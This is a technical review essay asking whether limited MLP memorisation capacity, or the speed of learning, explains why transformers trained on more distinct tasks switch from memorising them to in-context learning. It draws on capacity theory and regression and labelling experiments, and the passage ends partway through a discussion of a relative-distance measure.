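# Does an MLP's memorisation capacity limit when in-context learning emerges as training data grow?

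## What do memorisation, in-context learning and "more training examples" mean here?

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a trained model to solve a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A language model that receives "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and continues with "dog" seems to do this. But Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* that it is hard to tell how far such a model learns a new task from the examples and how far it retrieves one it was trained on. Much of the research on this question therefore uses small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks, so that the experimenter knows exactly what the training data contained. In these experiments, models trained on few distinct tasks tend to memorise them, while models trained on many tend to solve new ones from the prompt. Researchers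 still dispute whether this change happens because the model runs out of room to memorise.

The models are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents each element of a sequence as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, most of which combine two operations. Attention compares the vectors at different positions and moves information between them. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. An MLP alone cannot match a query against an example elsewhere in the prompt, but it can map an item to a label, so it is the obvious place to look for stored answers. However, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced a memorising circuit that needed attention as well as MLPs.

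### Telling memory from in-context learning

The cleanest setting is a labelling task. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) built the original from images of handwritten characters, and *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) simplified it. Before training, Nguyen and Reddy draw K items, each a random vector of 63 numbers, and randomly label each item +1 or −1. A training sequence consists of N (100 by default) item–label pairs from this pool, followed by one of the items in the sequence without its label, which the network has to supply. K, the number of distinct pairs, is the task diversity of the training data, and N is the context length.

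Each item always has the same label, and the prompt always contains a labelled copy of the query, so a network can answer correctly in two ways. It can find the copy in the prompt and read off its label, which is in-context learning (ICL). Or it can produce the label stored in its weights for that item, whatever the prompt contains, which is in-weights learning (IWL), or memorisation.

Accuracy on training sequences cannot distinguish ICL from IWL, so experimenters test each separately. To test ICL, they present items that never occurred in training, so the weights hold no information about them, and put the labels in the prompt. To test IWL, they present training items with their training labels but leave the query's own item and label out of the prompt, which then doesn't help with the answer. Raw scores on the two tests are not directly comparable when their chance levels differ. In the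 character task of Chan and colleagues, the ICL test counts only the two labels in the prompt, so guessing is right half the time, while on the IWL test it is right about 1 time in 1,600.

Some strategies fit neither description. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes networks that combine stored knowledge of an item with the labels in the prompt. They succeed when the correct label appears anywhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong item, and fall to chance when it is absent. Such a network fails the IWL test although its weights store information about the training items, so a low IWL score is weak evidence that nothing has been memorised. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) also caution that when every training prompt contains examples of the query's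 class, the IWL test uses a kind of sequence the network has never seen, and scores on it rise very slowly.

### Three ways to add training data

"More training examples" can mean more distinct tasks, which raises K. It can mean more sequences from each of the same K tasks. Or it can mean more training steps, that is, more updates to the weights. (Adding examples to each prompt is a separate change again, to N.)

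Raising the number of tasks, K, on a fixed training budget also reduces the number of examples per task, so either change could explain a drop in memorisation. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports linear regression experiments in which every training sequence is new. The number of sequences per task is roughly the number of steps times the batch size, divided by K. The standard run of 500,000 steps with 256 sequences each uses 128 million sequences, which is 125,000 per task when K is 1,024 but fewer than 4,000 when K is 32,768. Chan and colleagues found that in their labelling task, even at equal exposure per class, a network trained on 1,600 classes was much slower to reach a given level of IWL, so having fewer examples per class cannot be the only cause.

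Larger batches add sequences without adding updates, which separates the second meaning from the third. Some theoretical models separate them completely. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) fit a simplified attention layer by solving an equation, so their model has a number of tasks, a number of training sequences and a context length, but no training steps.

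The distinction matters because different kinds of "more" can have opposite effects. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found across three artificial settings that adding tasks at a fixed training length moved transformers towards solving new tasks, while adding training steps at intermediate K moved them back towards memorisation. Extra training sequences can also favour memorisation in kernel regression, a simpler learning method that has no training steps. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) calculate that, with K fixed at 16, this method's error on new tasks first falls and then rises as training sequences accumulate.

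Raventós and colleagues report an exception, in which more sequences per task made their transformers better at new tasks once K was above a certain value. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because they observed a slow drift towards memorisation even at high K.

Total dataset size alone doesn't determine how ICL develops. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 classes of 20 images and the other with 1,600 classes of 160. ICL peaked higher and faded more gradually with 12,800 classes.

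### The memorising and generalising predictors

For linear regression, we can write down exactly what a perfect memoriser would do. A task is a weight vector w. The prompt contains N examples in which y equals w·x plus noise of variance σ², and the network must predict y for one more x. Before training, the experimenter draws K weight vectors from a standard normal distribution and builds each training sequence from one of them. New tasks use fresh vectors from the same distribution.

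In this setting, even a model that has memorised its training tasks must use the prompt to identify which task the examples come from. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore count memorising as one strategy for in-context learning. Lu and colleagues reserve "true" in-context learning for tasks absent from training. The narrower usage is more helpful here because a model can succeed on the training tasks whether or not it has memorised them.

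The memorising predictor is the best possible predictor for someone who knows the K training tasks and assumes that the prompt comes from one of them. It estimates the weight vector as an average of the stored vectors, each weighted by how well it fits the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,w_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-w_k^{\top}x_i)^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-w_j^{\top}x_i)^2\right)}$$

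The generalising predictor is the best possible predictor for tasks drawn from the whole distribution from which the training tasks were sampled. For normally distributed weight vectors it is ridge regression, a least-squares fit to the prompt with a pull towards zero that keeps a few noisy examples from counting for too much:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

The rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, y is the list of their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This formula does not use the stored tasks. Multiplying either estimate by the new x gives the prediction.

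A one-dimensional case shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the stored tasks have slopes −1 and +1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt comes from a new task with slope 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every input in the prompt is 1 and the noise happens to be zero, so every output is 0.4.

After one example, the slope +1 misses by 0.6 and the slope −1 by 1.4. The formula converts these errors into odds of exp(3.2), about 25 to 1, in favour of +1. The memorising estimate is then 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (−1) = 0.92. Ridge regression gives 0.4 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.32. The table shows the predictions for a query of x = 2, both for this prompt and for one drawn from the stored task +1.

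| Task behind the prompt | Examples in prompt | Correct answer | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, slope 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.84 | 0.64 |
| New, slope 0.4 | 4 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| New, slope 0.4 | 16 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.79 |
| Stored, slope 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Stored, slope 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| Stored, slope 1 | 16 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

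On the new task, more examples make the memorising predictor worse because they only make it more confident in the nearer of two wrong answers, while ridge regression gets closer to the correct one. On the stored task, the memorising predictor is almost exactly right after a single example, and ridge regression needs many more to become as accurate.

In one dimension, a memoriser with thousands of stored slopes would have one close to any new slope, so the two predictors would nearly agree. But Lu and colleagues show that the number of tasks a memoriser must store to do well on new ones grows exponentially with the dimension. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on 20-dimensional regression with about 32 million different weight vectors, and calculated that even the best-matching of these would leave an average error of about 0.2 on a new task. With 40 examples in the prompt, the transformer's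 error was below 0.001. It reached a similar error when they trained it on only 10,000 distinct vectors.

### Why memorisation does not always win

The result with 10,000 vectors should be surprising. By definition, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible average loss on the training tasks, and training only pushes that loss down. Ridge regression does worse on those tasks, as the lower half of the table illustrates. Something must therefore have kept a network that ends up close to ridge regression from reaching the optimum it was trained towards. Turnbull and Simon call the situation "rather paradoxical". Wurgaft and colleagues also ask why such a network should land on the predictor that suits the true distribution of tasks, when it could fall short in many other ways.

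The puzzle is greater for regression than for the labelling task, because in regression a network that relies on ICL has a meaningfully higher training loss than it could reach by memorising. In the labelling task, relying on ICL raises the loss little or not at all when every training prompt contains a labelled example of the query's class, since copying that label is enough to solve the training task, as Singh and colleagues note of their own data.

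Raventós and colleagues raised the natural conjecture that a transformer cannot memorise all the tasks once there are enough of them. Nguyen and Reddy offered a competing explanation based on the speed of learning.

According to the capacity explanation, ICL appears once the number of tasks, K, exceeds what the network can store, because solving tasks from the prompt is then the best remaining way to reduce the loss.

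According to the kinetic explanation, in-context learning appears because the network learns it before it memorises all K tasks. Memorising takes longer as K grows, so this happens beyond some K, even if the network has enough capacity to memorise every task.

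## How many examples can an MLP memorise?

To test the capacity explanation, we need to know how many examples a network can store. The literature uses "capacity" for three different quantities. Representable capacity is the largest dataset that some setting of the weights fits exactly, whether or not training would find that setting. Trainable capacity is the largest dataset that gradient descent fits if it runs for as long as it needs. (Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.) Budgeted capacity is the largest dataset that gradient descent fits within a given number of steps.

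Budgeted capacity cannot exceed trainable capacity, which cannot exceed representable capacity. Only budgeted capacity bears directly on timing, because the kinetic explanation concerns how much a network has memorised by a given step. A theorem about representable capacity can still show that K is too large for the network to memorise every item, however long it trains.

### What the weights can represent

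The oldest answer is for a single threshold unit, which outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. Cover showed in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964) that such a unit can fit about two random points with random labels per weight. The argument is better known from a 1965 journal article, and Orhan (2014) gives a short derivation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

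Take K points in d dimensions, with no accidental alignments among them, and let C(K, d) be the number of ways of labelling them that a unit with d weights can produce. Now add one more point. Every labelling that the unit could already produce extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if the unit can produce the old labels with a boundary that runs exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt of the boundary then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension of freedom, so C(K, d−1) of the old labellings have this property. Therefore

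$$C(K+1,d)=C(K,d)+C(K,d-1),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad C(K,d)=2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{K-1}{i}.$$

There are 2^K possible labellings, so the unit can fit a random one with probability C(K, d)/2^K. This equals the probability of getting at most d−1 heads in K−1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 when K is at most d and one half when K is 2d. When d is large, it drops steeply around K = 2d. For example, a single threshold unit given the 63-number items of Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task could fit a random labelling of 100 items more than 99% of the time, 126 items half the time, and 150 items about 2.5% of the time.

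For this single unit, representable and trainable capacity are the same. Cover refers to the perceptron convergence theorem, which guarantees that the standard training rule finds a separating set of weights in a finite number of steps whenever one exists. The theorem does not fix that number in advance, so a limited training budget can still run out before the rule finds them.

Baum (1988) showed in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* that a hidden layer of K/d threshold units, rounded up, is enough to produce any binary labelling of K points without accidental alignments. Each unit has about d weights, so the network can memorise roughly one example per weight. This is half of Cover's figure because Baum's network must be able to produce every labelling, while Cover's unit only has to produce half of them. Extra hidden units don't seem to increase the number of random points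 memorised per weight. Kowalczyk, in *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks*, extended Cover's count to multi-layer networks that begin with a layer of threshold units, and again found a ceiling of two points per weight.

The numbers go up if we may choose the points to suit the network. The VC-dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest K for which some set of K points exists that the network can label in all 2^K ways. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, worked it out almost completely for networks of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. For the best network with W weights in L layers,

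$$c\,WL\log(W/L)\;\le\;\text{VC-dimension}\;\le\;C\,WL\log W,$$

where c and C are constants. With the number of layers fixed, this grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. Spreading the same number of weights over more layers raises it further.

However, a network that memorises must fit whatever data it is given. Sontag proved in 1997 that if the number of weights grows more slowly than the number of examples, K, there will always be some datasets the network cannot fit. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that such a network can still fit a large family of datasets. It proved that for points a minimum distance apart, the number of parameters need only grow as K to the power 2/3. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) reduced this to about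 the square root of K, up to logarithmic factors, and showed that nothing smaller is possible. At that rate, a million examples would need thousands of parameters.

So few parameters suffice because each one holds a great deal. The construction has three stages:

1. The first layers project all the points onto a line, keeping them at least a distance of 2 apart.
2. The network divides the line into roughly √K intervals with roughly √K points in each. For every interval, its weights contain two very long whole numbers. One strings together the positions of the points in that interval, written in binary, and the other strings together their labels. Given an input, the network selects the two numbers for the interval it falls in.
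3. The remaining layers read the first number a few digits at a time. When they reach a position that matches the input, they read the corresponding digits of the second number and output them as the label.

For a million examples with binary labels, each of these numbers needs on the order of a thousand bits or more, and the network needs on the order of a thousand layers to read them. Vardi and colleagues prove that both requirements are unavoidable, again up to logarithmic factors. A network limited to L layers needs about K/L parameters, and one whose weights have B bits each needs about K/B. The second limit follows from counting, since K random binary labels contain K bits of information and W weights of B bits can hold only about W × B, plus a little in the pattern of connections. An MLP inside a transformer usually has one hidden layer and weights of 16 or 32 bits, so it does not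 benefit from the square-root result, and its representable capacity is roughly proportional to its number of weights.

### What gradient descent finds

Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training could find weights like theirs, but there is little reason to expect that it could. To correct the label of one stored point, training would have to change a particular digit in the middle of a very long weight and leave the other digits alone, whereas gradient descent moves the whole weight slightly up or down. A weight stored in 16 bits would be too short to contain that digit.

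Training can provably achieve more modest storage. *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (Daniely, 2019) proves this for K random points on a sphere with random binary labels. Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a sample of the data, memorises them all in a network whose number of parameters is proportional to K, up to logarithmic factors. In another version of the guarantee, a number of steps proportional to K/ε² is enough to memorise all but a fraction ε of the points. This number grows with the amount of data, and it is a hundred times larger for missing 1% of the points than for missing 10%. But it is only an upper limit on the training needed, so training may need fewer steps.

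Daniely (2020), in *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks*, proved that a network can memorise many random points in a single step of gradient descent. With d inputs and q hidden units, and so about dq weights, the number of points is proportional to dq/log⁴(d). Unlike the 2019 proof, this one does not need unusual starting weights that make the network behave almost like a linear model. The result is of limited practical use at small sizes, because log⁴(d), using the natural logarithm, is already about 295 at d = 63. Still, it shows that memorising a large random dataset need not always be slow, so if memorisation is slow in a transformer, we need a reason specific to that network and how it trains.

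The guarantees for deeper networks have usually been weaker. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) reviews several results that require every layer's width to grow polynomially with the number of examples, which makes the networks far larger than those used in practice.

Experiments had already shown that real networks can be trained to memorise many examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image-recognition networks on images whose true labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels easily, and reached zero training error even when the images themselves were random pixels. On test images, the networks trained on random labels did no better than chance.

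This experiment gives only a lower limit on capacity, because the networks could memorise the whole training set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports that the same networks did well on new images when trained on the true labels, so they generalised despite having enough capacity to memorise. Generalisation is therefore weak evidence that a network lacked the capacity to memorise, at least for image classification.

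### What a training budget allows

Researchers usually measure what trained networks store in bits. A random binary label contains one bit, and a random choice among ten labels contains about 3.3 bits. Cover's two points per weight therefore equal two bits per weight.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person has a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Everything except the name comes to about 48 bits per person. They varied the number of people from 10,000 to 10 million and the model size from 1 million to half a billion parameters, and used the loss on the names and facts to calculate how many bits each model must have stored. When every fact occurred 1,000 times in training, GPT-2 models of all these sizes reached 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When every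 fact occurred only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

For example, the facts about 100,000 people, including their names, amount to about 5.8 million bits. A model with a little over 3 million parameters can store them nearly perfectly after 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, the model would need to be roughly twice as large.

Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the trained weights to 8 bits each, which did not reduce how much the models stored. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. If training had stored facts in the low-order digits of the weights, as the square-root construction does, rounding to 8 bits would have erased them. Trained language models apparently use a much simpler storage method, which fills about a quarter of the space in an 8-bit weight.

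In their most relevant experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the MLP layers from GPT-2. After 1,000 exposures, the model still stored about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can evidently store facts too. After 100 exposures, removing the MLPs cut the figure by a factor of more than 1.5. These figures are per remaining parameter, and MLPs hold a large share of a model's parameters, so a model without them does store less in total. But MLP weights seem to have no more storage capacity than attention weights. They help the model store facts in fewer exposures. The type of MLP matters in a similar way. The LLaMA and Mistral models use a "gated" MLP, which multiplies two sets of hidden values together. This made little difference after 1,000 exposures, but after 100 it left these models' capacity up to 1.3 times lower than GPT-2's. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to gated MLPs being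 less stable to train.

Other training data can also use up capacity. One experiment compared models with the same number of parameters, trained with and without junk data. In the training data with junk, one token in eight came from useful biographies and the rest were junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model trained with junk stored 20 times less useful knowledge than a model trained for 100 exposures without junk. With 300 exposures, it stored 3 times less than the same junk-free model, and with 1,000 exposures, 1.3 times less.

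Biographies require a full language model, so they don't isolate the MLP. Liu (2026), in *Memory 2*, measured one almost by itself. The inputs were random vectors of 10 numbers, each with a random label out of 10, and the network was an MLP with one hidden layer followed by a linear output layer. Liu computed the stored information as

$$\text{bits}=\frac{(\log V-\ell)\,K}{\log 2},$$

where V is the number of labels, K the number of examples and ℓ the average loss at the end of training. A network that guesses has a loss of log V and scores zero, and one that has memorised everything has a loss of zero and scores the full 3.3 bits per example. The MLP stored 2.4 bits per parameter, or the equivalent of about 0.7 perfectly memorised examples. A purely linear model stored only 1 bit per parameter. Liu's result is close to that of Allen-Zhu and Li, and both are below the 3.6 bits that Morris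 and colleagues found for GPT-style transformers.

I would not lean on the decimals, since this is a single blog post about one small task.

As the dataset grew, the number of stored bits did not simply rise and level off, which Liu attributes to training problems that a lower learning rate would have reduced. With a sine activation function instead of the usual one, raising the frequency increased the capacity until training became unstable. Measured capacity can therefore differ considerably for the same number of weights, depending on how well gradient descent trains them.

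All these figures suggest that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that such estimates are too pessimistic. They trained one-layer transformers on sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts of the form (subject, relation, object) and searched for the narrowest network that could learn each set perfectly. Width here means the length of the vectors that the transformer passes between its layers. A run counted as a success only if it held 100% accuracy for 50 steps within a limit of 40,000. Every step used the whole dataset, so the network could see each fact up to 40,000 times. They tried 60 combinations of training settings for each dataset under each of two learning-rate schedules.

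The necessary width rose from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. A logarithmic curve fits these results well, and each doubling of a large dataset requires about two more units of width. Capacity therefore grows exponentially with width.

Basareh and colleagues attribute the gap with earlier work to short training and limited tuning. Xingyu Lu and colleagues, for example, trained for only 50 to 200 passes over the data when they found a linear relationship in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024). When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the necessary width grew much faster, roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75. Random batches also increased the necessary width, because an unlucky batch could undo progress that took many steps to recover. A fixed training budget gives each fact fewer exposures as the dataset grows,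 so the network appears to reach its capacity sooner than it does.

Their parameter counts suggest another cause, however. Each subject and object has its own trainable vector in an embedding table, which grows with the dataset and holds 99% of all parameters at 49,920 facts. Counting all parameters, the networks stored between 2.0 and 2.2 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets, almost exactly what Allen-Zhu and Li had found. Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while cutting the number of subjects and objects from 9,216 to 144 and adding relations to compensate. The necessary width rose from 6 to 46. Their numbers imply about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second, so the total number of parameters predicts capacity far better than the width does. In the labelling task, the items are fixed random vectors with no such table to train,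 so the exponential result gives no reason to expect an MLP to store exponentially many items.

As the width approached the minimum for perfect memorisation, the number of training steps needed rose exponentially. Longer training therefore lowers the measured minimum, but by less and less, which suggests that there is a real limit. At a width of 8, one layer could store 730 facts and sixteen layers 4,850, but the cap on training steps may have mattered more for the deeper networks. One-layer networks typically finished about halfway through the 40,000 steps, while those with more layers needed 77% to 91% of them. Basareh and colleagues think that longer training could raise the deeper networks' scores.

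A network can also fail to memorise every example while well below its capacity. Changalidis and Härmä (2025), in *Capacity Matters*, trained a one-layer transformer on facts from a medical database for 500 passes over the data. It learned 46,811 facts when given 50,000 and 86,776 when given 100,000. The larger dataset may have come with a larger embedding table, but that can't fully explain the difference, because in another experiment one-layer networks with widths from 16 to 128 all learned about 47,000 of the 50,000 facts. If capacity had been the limit, the wider networks should have learned more. Changalidis and Härmä do not know why the remaining facts went unlearned.

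Measured capacity therefore depends partly on training time. This makes it harder to tell the capacity and kinetic explanations apart, because a network that has memorised only some of its K tasks when training stops may be too small or may just need more training. The model with 3 million parameters would look too small for its 100,000 biographies after 100 exposures, but large enough after 1,000.

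## What changes as the number of distinct training tasks grows?

The dispute between the capacity and kinetic explanations began with the linear regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues. They varied the number of tasks, the amount of training and the network size, so their results are relevant to both explanations.

Each task has 8 weights, each training sequence contains 16 examples, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The network predicts every output from the examples before it, so one sequence contains 16 regression problems, the first with no earlier examples and the last with 15. The base network is a GPT-2-style transformer with 8 layers and a width of 128. A small one has 4 layers and a width of 64. In the standard run of 500,000 steps, the learning rate rises for the first half and falls for the second.

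Raventós and colleagues measured each trained network's error on fresh sequences, both from its training tasks and from new ones. They also measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and those of each of two methods, the memorising predictor and ridge regression. These differences show which method the network approximates, which its error alone may not show.

### From memorising to ridge regression

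With up to about 64 training tasks, the base network's error matches that of the memorising predictor on both training tasks and new ones. With more tasks, its error on new tasks falls towards that of ridge regression, while its error on training tasks rises above that of the memorising predictor.

The memorising predictor also improves on new tasks as K grows, but much more slowly than the network does, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the network's success on them.

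Raventós and colleagues tested networks on tasks between pairs of training tasks. They moved gradually from one training vector to the other, keeping the vector's length fixed at the pair's average. At the midpoint, a network trained on 2^5 tasks did as badly as the memorising predictor, while one trained on 2^10 tasks did better than that predictor but worse than ridge regression. A network trained on 2^15 tasks matched ridge regression along the whole path.

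### Locating the threshold

A curve of new-task error against K does not show where the change happens, because the error falls smoothly over many doublings of K and any cut-off would be arbitrary. Worse, a network whose predictions lie between those of the two predictors when training stops may still be approaching ridge regression, or may have already reached it and be moving towards memorisation.

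Raventós and colleagues therefore trained networks at the same K on different amounts of data and compared how far their predictions were from ridge regression. K is below the threshold if training on more sequences from the same tasks increases this distance, and above it if the distance shrinks. On a graph of the distance against K, the curves for two amounts of data cross at the threshold.

Raising the base network's batch size from 256 sequences to 512 and then 1,024 moved its predictions away from ridge regression when there were 2^10 to 2^14 training tasks. From 2^15 tasks upwards, the larger batches moved the predictions closer to ridge regression, although all the extra data came from the same limited set of tasks. The threshold therefore lies between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768). For the small network, it lies between 2^11 and 2^12 (2,048 and 4,096). The base network's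 threshold stayed in the same range when its tasks were drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal.

The choice of criterion affects where the crossover falls. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports an independent run of the same regression task and classifies its networks by their error at the end of training. By that criterion, networks trained on 2^12 or more tasks matched ridge regression. This threshold is at most a quarter of the number of tasks at the base network's crossover, though differences between the networks may account for part of the gap.

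Doubling the number of steps put the crossover in the same place as doubling the batch size. Raventós and colleagues also varied batch size and steps while holding the total number of sequences fixed, from 128 sequences for a million steps to 512 sequences for 250,000. The networks behaved identically at every K. Within this range, the outcome depends on how many sequences the network sees from each task, and not separately on the number of weight updates.

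### Does the network run out of room?

If limited capacity sets the threshold, a larger network should have a higher one. Adding width or layers raised the threshold in the small network, but adding width had no visible effect in the base network. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity still matters at the small network's size but no longer does at the base network's. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar tapering effect of width in another setting, and attributes the transition itself to the shrinking amount of data per task.

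Even the result for the small network does not single out capacity, since a larger network may also memorise in fewer steps. Nor does it single out the MLPs, because widening a GPT-2-style transformer widens its attention layers too. (When Wurgaft and colleagues widened only the MLPs, memorisation did extend to more tasks.)

Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, over three orders of magnitude, and the base network's threshold fell consistently. This fits either explanation, because smaller weights could limit what the network can store or how quickly it stores it. Above the threshold, however, networks with more weight decay ended up further from ridge regression.

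Comparing a network's parameter count with the amount it must memorise gives a rough estimate of how much of its capacity the training tasks would use. A GPT-2-style transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, and a network that memorises the tasks must store K vectors, each with as many numbers as the task has dimensions. The table includes a third, larger network, which Raventós and colleagues trained on tasks of several different dimensions. Each time they doubled the dimension, they also doubled the number of examples per prompt, and they scaled the noise to keep the problem comparably hard.

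| Network | Parameters | Dimensions | Threshold (tasks) | Numbers to store at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (4 layers, width 64) | 0.2 million | 8 | 2^11 to 2^12 | 16,000 to 33,000 |
| Base (8 layers, width 128) | 1.6 million | 8 | 2^14 to 2^15 | 131,000 to 262,000 |
| Large (12 layers, width 256) | 9.4 million | 8 | about 2^14 | 131,000 |
| Large | 9.4 million | 16 | about 2^15 | 524,000 |
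| Large | 9.4 million | 32 | about 2^16 | 2.1 million |

The first two rows look like good evidence for the capacity explanation. The base network has eight times as many parameters as the small one, and its threshold is roughly eight times as high. But the large network has six times as many parameters again, and its threshold in 8 dimensions is no higher. (It trained at a lower learning rate, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

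The last three rows are harder still to reconcile with a fixed storage limit. If the large network had reached its limit at 2^14 tasks in 8 dimensions, it should have reached it with fewer tasks when each task became four times as long. Instead, its threshold rose fourfold, so there were sixteen times as many numbers to store at the threshold. Raventós and colleagues emphasise that the threshold grows only in proportion to the dimension, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. The result is also evidence that the large network had spare capacity in 8 dimensions, which seems at least as important.

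Suppose each stored number needs 8 bits and each parameter holds 2 bits, the capacity Allen-Zhu and Li measured for biographical facts. Every network in the table could then store all its tasks at the threshold, and the large network in 8 dimensions could store about eighteen times as many. This estimate leaves out the parameters needed to compare the prompt with the stored tasks, so it does not rule out a capacity limit, particularly for the small network, which has little capacity to spare.

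A much lower threshold in another network also suggests that capacity is not the limit. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained a transformer with 2 layers, a width of 512 and 2.65 million parameters on the 8-dimensional problem. By the end of training, it behaved as if it had memorised the tasks when there were up to 128 of them, and it approximated ridge regression when there were 362 or more. Storing 362 tasks takes about 2,900 numbers, or one for every 900 parameters. Carroll and colleagues still do not rule out a capacity limit, and no one has shown how accurately two layers can perform the memorising calculation for several hundred tasks.

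A network with limited capacity might also store every task, but too imprecisely to tell similar tasks apart. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring the memorising predictor, so that it treated each stored task as the centre of a small cloud of possible tasks. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with stored slopes of −1 and +1, a blurred memoriser could give some weight to the true slope of 0.4. The researchers chose the amount of blur that gave the best results on new tasks, which favours this explanation. With 2^13 or more training tasks, the network still did better than the blurred memoriser.

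This counts against the idea that a network above the threshold is just memorising its tasks imprecisely. It is still consistent with the broader capacity explanation, that a network learns a different method when it cannot store its tasks. It also does not settle whether networks trained on fewer than 2^13 tasks store them imprecisely.

### Does the network run out of time?

Raventós and colleagues argue against the other simple possibility, which is that networks above the threshold are underfitted and would also memorise with longer training. They trained small networks for 2 million steps, four times the usual length, with batches of 512, and the threshold stayed between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. Above it, the learning curves closely resembled those of a network that received a new task in every sequence and so had nothing to memorise.

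They also tracked when memorisation begins to win. Below the threshold, a network's distance from ridge regression shrinks until some step t\* and then grows again. Up to 2^10 tasks, this turning point follows a simple law,

$$t^*\propto K^{0.47},$$

so that doubling the number of tasks delays it by a factor of about 1.4. Above 2^10 tasks the law breaks. The distance kept shrinking until the end of the run, even though the law predicted a turning point before then. (The break comes slightly below the crossover at 2^11 to 2^12, so the two ways of locating the change do not agree exactly.)

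If the law had continued to hold for the longer run, four times as much training would have been enough to reach the turning point with about 19 times as many tasks (4^(1/0.47) ≈ 19). The threshold should then have moved from around 2^11.5 to almost 2^16, but it did not move.

However, a steeper law could have gone undetected, because the experiment locates the threshold only to within a factor of two. If the training time before the turning point grew faster than the square of K, quadrupling the training would raise the threshold by less than a factor of two. This is plausible, since Wurgaft and colleagues found in a related setting that the time before memorisation takes over grows faster than in proportion to K. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were finite and that the learning rate decayed. It reached zero by the end of the long run, so the network was changing more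 and more slowly when a late turn towards memorisation might have begun.

Wurgaft and colleagues, who report a drift towards memorisation even at high K, trained regression networks for 100,000 steps and measured the distance to both predictors. With 256 or 512 tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and the memorising predictor at the same time, and approached the memorising predictor faster. They summarise this with a relative distance,

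$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{d_{\text{gen}}-d_{\text{mem}}}{d_{\text{between}}}\right),$$

where the three distances are those from the network to the generalising predictor, from the network to the memorising predictor, and between the two predictors. It is 0 for a perfect generaliser and 1 for a perfect memoriser.

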